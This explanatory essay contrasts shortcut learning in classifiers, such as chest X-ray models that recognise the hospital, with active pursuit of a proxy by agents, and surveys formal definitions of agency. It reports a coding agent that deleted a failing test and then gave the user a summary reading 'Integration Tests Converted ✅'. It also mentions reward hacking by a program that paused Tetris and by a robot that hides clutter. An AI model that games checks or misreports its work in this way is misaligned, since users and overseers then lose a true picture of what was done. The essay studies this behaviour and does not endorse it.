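# Shortcut learning in classifiers versus active pursuit of a proxy by acting systems

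## Classifiers, acting systems and proxies: the background

A proxy is a measured quantity, such as clicks or profit, that stands in for what people want. A machine-learning system can score well on a proxy and still fail at its intended job. In shortcut learning, this happens because a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, learns to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in its data. Systems that act, such as robots and software agents, can also fail by changing their surroundings, or the measuring instrument itself, so that the score rises. This is active pursuit of a proxy if the system behaves that way because doing so raises the score.

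Chest X-ray classifiers are a standard example of shortcut learning. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on scans from hospitals that had contributed no training data. A network could also identify which hospital system a scan came from almost without error, partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's scans than in another's, so a network that recognised the hospital could guess the diagnosis fairly well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the model as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, found that chest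 X-ray classifiers still diagnosed better than chance when the lungs were blacked out, although some of the conditions tested, such as an enlarged heart, can show outside the lungs.

The other case comes from ordinary software work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reproduces part of a session with a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. A user asked the agent to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. One of the tests was failing. The agent deleted it, so no test remained to detect the failure. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning and then gave the user a summary that included the line "Integration Tests Converted ✅".

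A user who looked only at the results would have been pleased with both systems. The classifier's fault lies entirely in the rule it uses to get from a scan to an answer. It did not alter the scans, the labels or the scoring, whereas the agent removed part of the instrument for judging its work. One transcript is not enough to establish whether the agent did this because a clean result scores better.

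### Classifiers and supervised learning

Developers build a classifier by supervised learning, that is, by fitting a rule to examples that already carry the right answer. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, set out the procedure in general terms. The learning algorithm receives $N$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$. In the X-ray task, $x_i$ would be the pixel values of one scan and $y_i$ its label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The algorithm searches a space of candidate rules for the rule $h$ with the lowest average loss,

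$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, h(x_i)),$$

where $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. In the simplest version $L$ is 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the average is just the error rate. In a neural network the candidate rules differ in their weights, the adjustable numbers that fix how strongly one unit affects the next. Training consists of a great many small changes to the weights, made so as to bring the loss down. The pneumonia network had about seven million such numbers, which is one reason why nobody can simply read off what rule it has learned.

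Developers seek low loss on the training examples as a means to low expected loss on the inputs that the classifier will meet later, $\sum_x D(x)\,L(y, h(x))$, where $D(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$. To estimate this expected loss, they hold back part of the labelled data as a test set and score the finished rule on it. A good score shows that the rule carries over to new data of the same kind, but not which features it uses. A rule that relies on a metal token in the scans will work equally well on the training and test sets if the token appears in both. Larger and newer models still have this problem. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) digitally added a single disease to X-rays and found that the predictions of current models shifted for other diseases too.

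$D$ does not depend on the rule $h$, which appears only in the loss, so the classifier's answer about one scan has no effect on the next scan or its label. This is the sense in which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised learning as "passively mapping inputs to outputs".

### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

Often nobody can supply examples of the right behaviour, but scoring an attempt is easy enough. Barto and Dietterich give the example of a person looking for a mobile-phone signal in an unfamiliar place. The signal bars show the strength at the current spot but not which way to walk. The person has to move about and compare readings, and next time can go straight to the spot that worked. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for this kind of search. The learner picks an $x$, observes a numerical reward $R(x)$, and looks for the $x^*$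 with the highest reward.

An acting system chooses its own inputs and only needs to find one that yields reward, whereas a supervised learner needs to be right on average across inputs drawn from a fixed distribution $D$.

Most tasks of interest take more than one step, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the general case as a loop. At step $t$, an agent has an internal state $z_t$, and its policy $\pi$ selects an action, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns an observation $o_{t+1}$. The agent uses this to update its state and then acts again. A policy is the learned rule by which an acting system chooses its next action from what it observes. It plays the same role in the agent as $h$ does in a classifier, except that its outputs help determine its next inputs and later rewards.

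Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Over many trials, training strengthens the actions that lead to more reward in the long run. Suppose the designers want a tidy house and reward the robot for reducing visible clutter. Putting things in the wrong cupboards or pushing them under the table will then earn as much reward as tidying. The robot can discover these actions even if the designers never thought of them, because it learns by trying things out.

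An acting system is one whose outputs change what it later observes or the score it receives. Whether a system is one depends on how people use it as well as how they trained it, so the division between passive and acting systems only partly matches the one between supervised and reinforcement learning. Barto and Dietterich point out that one can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by treating a small loss as a large reward, though the reverse is not possible in general. An X-ray classifier trained that way would receive rewards, but its answers would still have no effect on the next scan. Some predictors trained on labelled examples, however, do have effects once people start using them. One of Barto and Dietterich's examples of supervised learning is a program that predicts the profit from giving an applicant a credit card. A bank that follows the predictions will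 see repayment records only for the applicants it accepted, so this year's predictions shape next year's training data.

### Training and deployment

Training is the phase in which developers adjust a system's weights, and deployment is the period of use that follows. The OECD's *What is AI*, which explains the member countries' agreed definition of an AI system, distinguishes a building phase from runtime. It also describes systems that can keep adapting after release, such as a speech recogniser that adapts to one person's voice or a music recommender that adapts to one listener's taste. Developers may train a system once, at intervals or continually.

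Language models go through several kinds of training before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, developers begin with pre-training, in which the model processes an immense amount of text and other data. Dharna and colleagues class this as supervised learning, with the next word in effect serving as the label. Post-training follows and usually includes reinforcement learning. In one kind, the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. In another, used for mathematics and programming, the reward depends on whether the answer is verifiably correct, for instance whether code passes its tests. To turn the model into an agent, developers add software that gives it memory and tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines such an agent as an AI that can plan towards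 goals, adapt during a task with many steps, and interact with its environment, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight.

A coding agent's behaviour comes partly from imitating text that people wrote, presumably including the work of programmers who deleted inconvenient tests, and partly from being rewarded for results. When a deployed agent deletes a test, we cannot tell from the deletion alone whether imitation or reward is responsible.

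A deployed agent can also respond to what it observes without any change to its weights. In the session that Zhang describes, the agent found a failing test and removed it during a single job. So "the system adjusted its behaviour to get a better score" could mean that the training algorithm changed the system slowly, over many thousands of attempts, or that the finished system changed its own behaviour within an afternoon. Evidence of the first kind of adjustment is not necessarily evidence of the second.

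### Why there is nearly always a proxy

Both kinds of training need a number to optimize, but the things people care about seldom come as numbers, so people measure proxies instead. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) collects examples. Clicks stand in for what a company's users like, pupils' test scores for how effective teachers are, and arrests for crime. Google used the hours people spent watching YouTube as a proxy for how happy they were with the videos.

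The substitution can be hard to spot. Thomas and Uminsky describe how Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in medical records that best predict a stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury and colonoscopy, which make no sense as causes. The data recorded billing codes for stroke, not strokes themselves, and a patient gets such a code only by going to a doctor, having the right tests and receiving the diagnosis. The model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care. Labels for X-rays raise a similar problem. In the study by Zech and colleagues, most of the labels came from software that processed radiologists' written reports, but a doctor needs a patient's symptoms as well as a scan to diagnose pneumonia. A classifier that matched every label would have reproduced the reports, which is close to detecting pneumonia but not the same.

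*SpecBench* (2026), a set of tasks in which coding agents build whole programs from scratch, explicitly treats the validation tests that the agent can see as the proxy and uses held-out tests to represent the true objective. Strictly speaking, the held-out tests are a proxy too, but they are harder for the agent to aim at.

People generally choose a proxy because it rises and falls with what they want, but this is weaker support for the choice than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) states the problem formally. Let $M$ be the proxy and $V$ the value that people actually place on the outcome, and suppose that the two correlate in existing data $\mathcal{D}_0$, so that $\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathcal{D}_0}(M,V) > 0$. A policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected proxy, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[M]$, does not necessarily maximise the expected value, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V]$, because the correlation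 describes past outcomes, whereas the expectations concern what would happen if the system followed $\pi$.

Software tests are one example of a proxy. Among programs that people wrote in earnest, those that pass more of their tests probably work better. This correlation can't be used to judge programs whose failing tests someone has deleted, because the sample included hardly any of them. An agent with permission to edit the test files can produce any number of such programs. This doesn't mean that every proxy becomes harmful under optimization pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* states explicitly that the outcome depends on the measure, the choices open to the system and the environment.

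People also exploit proxies, and this is easy to mistake for something the software did. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading programs that give good marks to computer-generated gibberish if it contains many sophisticated words. When a student takes advantage of this, the student is gaming the measure and the program is only applying its rule.

### The questions at issue

Loosely speaking, the X-ray classifier and the coding agent each did well on a proxy that differed from what their users wanted. A similar description appears in the argument that advanced AI could become dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a version of that argument whose first premise is that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, roughly, agents whose goals are not the ones people intended. One reason to expect this is that nobody can formalise human values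 precisely, so developers often reward agents for proxy goals. The paper also observes that some misalignment would be unsurprising, but that the conclusion that humanity will lose power requires misalignment in a much stronger sense.

The argument is about agents, but people regularly cite classifier failures as evidence for it. Why they do, and whether a classifier's reliance on a metal token in an X-ray is relevant, depends on what separates a shortcut from active pursuit of a proxy. An agent that deletes a test is easy to distinguish from a classifier that misreads a scan. Other systems are much harder to classify, such as a recommender that learned from people's clicks and now influences what they click on, or a trading program whose own orders move the price it predicts. Classifying them would require specifying what observations would show that a system acts as it does because of the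 effect on its score, and then checking which systems now in use meet that description.

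## How classifiers learn shortcuts

Several different rules can usually account for the same training examples. Geirhos and colleagues arrange the possible rules in four nested sets. The largest contains every rule a classifier could apply, most of them useless. The second contains the rules that give the right answers on the training data, including some that work nowhere else, such as a rule that memorises each training picture. The third contains only the rules that also succeed on new data of the same kind. The fourth and smallest contains the rule that people intended. A shortcut belongs to the third set but not the fourth. It does well on the training data and on an ordinary test set, but fails when the accidental correlation it relies on disappears.

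In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. Both shapes were white, but the moons were smaller. At least three rules therefore work: going by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. All three also work on an ordinary test set, because it has the same layout as the training set. When the researchers tested the network on pictures in which position no longer matched shape, it did no better than guessing, so it had evidently learned to go by position.

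An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, so that a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. An ordinary test estimates a rule's expected loss under the training distribution $D$, whereas an out-of-distribution test estimates it under another distribution $D'$. A shortcut has a low loss under $D$ and a high one under $D'$. The choice of $D'$ determines which shortcuts the test detects. Varying the sizes of the stars and moons would have caught a network that counted white pixels, but not one that relied on position.

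The preference for shape comes from people, since nothing in the training pictures marks it as the right thing to look at. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. Relying on the background is a shortcut if the task is to identify the kind of bird, but if the task is to sort the photographs by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction.

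### Where shortcuts come from

Shortcuts depend on correlations in the data. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how someone assembled the data set. Either kind of correlation is harmless unless a model relies on it, and only then is it a shortcut.

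Classifiers often learn shortcuts because training rewards any feature that separates the categories, even one that has little to do with what defines them. For example, image classifiers that rely on texture will label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, adds to the problem. It penalizes each example by the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Once an easy feature predicts the labels well, little loss remains, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this encourages networks to stop learning.

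Networks also favour some features over others that predict the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data in which the intended feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. A second feature did so only 85% of the time, but its signal in the input was 64 times as strong. Networks with nonlinear hidden units relied on the stronger signal more than a statistically ideal classifier would, and this bias was greater in deeper networks. Linear networks showed little of it. In another experiment, an image classifier relied more on a large circle than on a smaller square, even though the square predicted the label better. This may help explain why backgrounds, which fill so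 much of a photograph, influence classifiers so strongly.

People often call this a bias towards simple rules, but a rule that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. In the stars-and-moons task, the network had to combine height and left-right position, because neither is enough by itself. A convolutional network could not have used that rule, because it applies the same small filters all over the image.

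It is tempting to conclude that more data will solve the problem. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more complicated answer. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. In simplified notation, a rule $p$ has a total cost of

$$C(p) + N\,e(p),$$

where $C(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $e(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A crude rule has a small $C$ and a large $e$. If the intended rule is more complex but predicts better, it becomes the cheaper of the two when

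$$N > \frac{C(p_{\text{intended}}) - C(p_{\text{shortcut}})}{e(p_{\text{shortcut}}) - e(p_{\text{intended}})}.$$

Suppose the intended rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves half a bit per example. It then gives a shorter total description once there are more than 20,000 examples. But a still more complex rule may predict the training labels even better by identifying each example's environment and adjusting its answer to match. With enough data, that rule gives the shortest total description, and it can fail in a new environment. Marty and colleagues tested this account on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and found that networks switched between features as the theory predicted. On this account, collecting more scans from the same two hospitals could stop a network from learning a crude shortcut but later lead it to learn a subtle,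 hospital-specific one.

### An example with two hospitals

Medical studies usually evaluate a classifier by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and an uninformative ranking has an AUC of 0.5.

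Imagine two hospitals that each supply 1,000 scans. Hospital A has 400 pneumonia cases and hospital B has 50. Now take a rule that ignores the lungs entirely and gives every scan from A a score of 0.40 and every scan from B a score of 0.05. There are 450 patients with pneumonia and 1,550 without, which makes 697,500 pairs to compare. In 380,000 of them, the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, so the rule ranks them correctly. In 287,500 pairs both patients are at the same hospital and tie. The remaining 30,000 come out the wrong way round. The AUC is therefore

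$$\frac{380{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}(287{,}500)}{697{,}500} \approx 0.75.$$

Within any one new hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. It is also 0.50 within A and within B, so an evaluator could detect this rule in the original data by computing the AUC separately for each hospital.

Training would favour a rule that predicts pneumonia from the hospital because it lowers the loss. Predicting the overall pneumonia rate of 22.5% for every patient gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.533. Using each hospital's own rate lowers it to 0.436. The error rate does not change, because pneumonia is the less likely answer at both hospitals, so the best yes-or-no guess is "no" for every patient, with or without the hospital cue.

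### The pneumonia study

Zech and colleagues found the same problem in real scans. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai scans, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans. The researchers trained one network on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both, and kept the Indiana scans for testing. All AUCs below are for scans that were not used in training.

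| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network reached an AUC of 0.931, but within either hospital it was about as good as the network trained on that hospital alone. Most of the apparent gain from more varied training data came from comparing patients across hospitals, where simply sorting them by hospital achieved an AUC of 0.861. Those comparisons are of little use to a doctor at Mount Sinai who wants to know which Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia.

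The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. The jointly trained network still scored higher there than either of the others, and Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so all three estimates are rough. Zech and colleagues found more convincing evidence by drawing new training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. They fixed the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network had an AUC of 0.739 on pooled scans from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, which made the hospital a better clue to pneumonia, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

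By varying the pneumonia rates, this experiment links the hospital to the diagnosis, which the metal token finding alone does not do. That finding came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, although Geirhos and colleagues conflate the two networks in their summary. A network's ability to identify the hospital from a scan does not establish that a pneumonia classifier uses that information, a distinction that *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) draws for models in general. Cropping out the token would not have helped much either. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

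### How newer models fare

The networks of 2018 are old, but one design from that study is still in use. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained it and a newer design, a vision transformer, on NIH scans and tested both on scans from Stanford and Hanoi. Ranking held up fairly well. The older design's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings shared with Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with Hanoi, probably because panels of radiologists had supplied cleaner labels there.

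A tool that alerts doctors needs a cut-off score above which it reports a finding, and Chapagai and colleagues set theirs on NIH data. At the NIH, the older design caught 42.4% of cases of oedema, or fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it caught only 0.8%, although it still ranked those patients well, and the transformer caught none. Shortcut learning may not explain all of this drop, since a difference in patients or equipment could shift every score up or down together.

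Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung and then miss patients who have not yet been treated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on scans with drains and 0.770 on scans without. The paper's own classifier, trained on image features from MedCLIP, a model that had learned from X-rays and medical text, scored 0.840 and 0.812. This gap is much smaller, but the drain labels were unreliable. Of five images the researchers inspected, three showed a drain that had not been labelled.

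General models that take both images and text also have shortcuts. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on multiple-choice medical questions. Their average accuracy was 62.63% with the image, question and answer options, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the options. Some of the text is legitimate clinical information, so a correct answer without the image is not always a shortcut. But in 306 questions the right option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the others, and when the researchers evened out the options without changing the medical content, accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points.

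### Detecting a shortcut

A popular safeguard is the saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a prediction. It is meant to help a doctor notice when the classifier has relied on the wrong part of the image. In tests by Chapagai and colleagues, the peak of the older design's map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a point themselves. Measuring how well the map concentrated on the chest barely improved error detection beyond using the classifier's confidence alone.

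Evaluators learn more by breaking the suspected correlation and measuring the score again, or by testing how well the suspected cue predicts the diagnosis on its own, as the hospital-only ranking did. Testing at a new hospital breaks correlations specific to the old one, but it will not catch reliance on chest drains, because drains accompany collapsed lungs at every hospital. To break correlations like that, evaluators have to choose or reweight the cases. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) did this in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* for what doctors could already have known about a patient before the X-ray. The models did worse once that information no longer correlated with the diagnosis.

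A classifier may score lower on new data because the cases are harder or the labels noisier, so a lower score alone does not prove that it learned a shortcut. The evidence is strongest when researchers vary one correlation, hold the rest of the set-up fixed, and find that the score changes with that correlation, as in the experiment with pneumonia rates.

### What the classifier does not do

None of these classifiers does anything to make its cue appear. Technicians place the metal tokens, doctors insert the drains, and exam writers make the right answer too long. If Mount Sinai changed its scanners, a classifier that relied on their traces would apply the same rule to the new scans and get more of them wrong. It would do nothing to bring back the old scanners or keep its score up in another way, so someone would have to retrain it.

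Training selected the hospital cue because using it lowered the loss, and this worked only because the cue was already correlated with the labels in the data. For the same reason, accuracy falls when the cue is absent, and anyone with correct labels can measure the drop.

### Morgan's Canon, abilities and goals

Rats once found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they appeared to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising given their poor colour vision. Geirhos and colleagues use the story to introduce Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. Under their "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut is enough to account for its results. By this rule, the AUC of 0.931 is not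 evidence that the network understood pneumonia better than the networks trained at one hospital. Wang and colleagues are similarly cautious in *MedQA-MM*, where they use "route" to mean the inputs that can support an answer and make no claim about the model's hidden cognition.

As worded, the machine-learning version covers abilities but not goals. The rat example shows that these are separate questions. The discovery about the paint refuted the claim that the rats were using colour vision, but it had no bearing on whether they ran the maze to get something at the end of it. Similarly, finding that a system uses a crude cue does not settle whether it is pursuing anything.

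Morgan's original rule was about psychological processes in general, so it can naturally be extended to say that we should not credit a system with a goal if a fixed response to a cue explains its behaviour equally well. By that rule, we should not credit the X-ray classifier with a goal, because giving higher scores to scans that look like Mount Sinai's explains both its successes in New York and its failures in Indiana. Assuming that it also wants a high AUC would not help us predict anything more.

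The extended rule still permits crediting a system with a goal when the simpler explanation is inadequate. A fixed response should persist even when it no longer raises the system's score. If the system instead switches, without retraining, to whatever now raises its score, a single fixed response no longer explains its behavior. For systems that act, one successful episode often fits both explanations. This is true of a program, also on Geirhos and colleagues' list of shortcuts, that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Under the Canon, that evidence alone is not enough to credit the program with a goal, though it may have one.

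## What makes the pursuit of a proxy active

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would charge a different price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. A fixed response to a cue, by contrast, continues even after it has stopped working.

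The definition concerns what a system would do if conditions changed, so a record of its behavior under one set of conditions is rarely enough to apply it. Someone has to change the conditions and observe the system, or understand how it works well enough to predict what it would do.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

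$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

If it heads left, the chance is 0.30, so it should head right.

Suppose someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that $q = 0.1$. Heading left now gives the 0.70 chance. The same happens if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so slippery that $p = 0.25$, because heading left is then the best way to reach the right-hand square. If both change, heading right is best again. The advantage of heading right is always $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which is 0.4 with the original numbers and is negative when exactly one of $p$ and $q$ is below one half.

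A mouse that switches to going left after either change counts as an agent. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would do just as well in the original setting, but would get the cheese only 30% of the time after either change.

The real mouse needs a chance to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the same grid repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier rounds. If someone moved the cheese just once, after the mouse had settled on a habit, we would learn little from its failure to respond.

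Kenton and colleagues also include a control in which the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. Moving the cheese should then make no difference to its choice. If the choice still followed the cheese, pursuit of the cheese would not explain it. Another test separates ends from means by making the cheese arrive at random, wherever the mouse goes. A mouse that cares only about cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. In principle, the same method could show whether a coding agent favours passing tests for its own sake or only as a way to get a user's approval. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always takes the option with the highest expected payoff.

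### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe as well as a purpose-built plug, but the rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues call its effect on the water accidentally optimal and do not count the rock as an agent.

A thermostat is less clear-cut. If someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

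Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. If the buttons in a game did something different, training would produce a different policy. After training, developers usually freeze the weights, and the frozen policy will generally keep choosing the old actions even if they no longer work. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but usually not the frozen policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

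By this standard, the process that trains an X-ray classifier is also an agent in a thin sense, because different labels would have produced a different rule. The definition alone therefore does not separate shortcut learning from active pursuit of a proxy. Active pursuit also requires that the system's outputs affect the world or the measuring instrument. A robot that pushes clutter under the table changes the room that its reward depends on, whereas a classifier's answer affects its score only because someone compares the answer with a label.

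### Adjusting without retraining

A language-model agent also usually runs on frozen weights, but each of its actions depends on everything in its context, including its instructions, the files it has read and the error message from its last command. So if a command stops working, the agent may try something else. If it does, the deployed system meets Kenton and colleagues' definition without relying on its training process.

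*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) distinguishes between coping with a changed setting by retraining in it and coping by applying existing knowledge. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an additional treatment has to make good decisions straight away, without trying things at random. Richens and Everitt prove that any system able to cope well with a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Their proof covers only tasks in which the system's decisions do not affect the environment, though they expect it to extend to others. The conclusion also depends on the range of changes being wide, so a coding agent that gets around one broken command has not demonstrated a general understanding of cause and effect.

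Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through mazes given as text. They mirrored and rotated the mazes and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance, so the model was not just defaulting to one direction. They also placed a key in some mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every trial. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, it picked up the key in only 17% of trials. The weights were the same in both cases, and whether the model took the key depended mostly on whether the key was useful.

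The model's moves did not depend entirely on their consequences. In the maze without a door, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key that lay on one of them 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. The same system can evidently adjust to consequences and respond to a familiar cue within one task, so finding one behaviour does not rule out the other.

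### Rival accounts and measures

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance. In 2018, Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a formal test. Under this test, a system resembles an agent if we can describe its behaviour more briefly by assuming that it optimises some objective. Kenton and colleagues raise two problems with this compression test. When a system, like the mouse, has only two options, there is little to compress. The test is also based only on what the system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

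*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a given objective, more or less competently, than by guessing at random. For example, a mouse that can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the best prediction of this kind has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

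MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for any objective that the system cannot affect. For example, if a pneumonia classifier's answers do not affect who falls ill, it cannot be goal-directed towards reducing the number of cases. A high score is harder to interpret because it depends only on behaviour in the current environment, so a reflex that suits that environment scores as well as behaviour that would adapt to a new one.

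Later measures try to separate goal-directedness from ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as

$$\frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average performance, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the performance of random actions, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model could achieve by making full use of its abilities. They estimated $R_{\text{full}}$ by testing the necessary skills separately. The models had to build towers from simulated blocks. In some tasks they could measure each block as often as they liked, but the readings were noisy. In others, random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones. Most of the models, which were current in early 2025, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Since a user had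 assigned these goals, the results do not reveal whether a model would pursue a proxy that nobody asked it to pursue. They do imply that a system's failure to adapt may reflect a lack of ability and is therefore weak evidence that it has no goal.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of Kenton and colleagues' causal definition that explicitly requires a system to represent how actions relate to outcomes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, describes a different approach by Chiappetta and Mahari, who drew on American case law and philosophy to define intentional behaviour. Their evaluation partly checks whether a system keeps the same goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it. However, a system can keep a goal without adapting how it pursues it. A thermostat, for example, can keep the same target all winter but has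 only one way of reaching it.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on choices an observer makes, such as where to draw the system's boundary and what to count as adaptation. A frozen policy is adaptive if any change in its output counts, but not if adapting means coming to respond differently to the same input. The definition of adaptation therefore matters for language-model agents. Such an agent changes course after a failed command because the failure is now in its context, but given exactly the same context, the model assigns the same probabilities to its next action, just as a frozen game-playing policy would.

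Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the investigator includes. They discuss a common design in which one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions based on those predictions. The actor alone responds only to the critic's predictions, whereas the two components together respond to changes in the world. An investigator who treated only one of them as the agent could therefore overlook what the whole system is doing.

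Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on the observer, it is no longer an objective feature of the system. They propose a requirement based on internal workings: a system can be an agent only if its past activity changes its own rules for transforming information. Thermostats don't meet this requirement, even those that adjust their thresholds. Whether a language-model agent meets it depends on whether "rules" means the frozen weights or the whole procedure, including the growing context, so applying the requirement still involves the choice of frame that Kagan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

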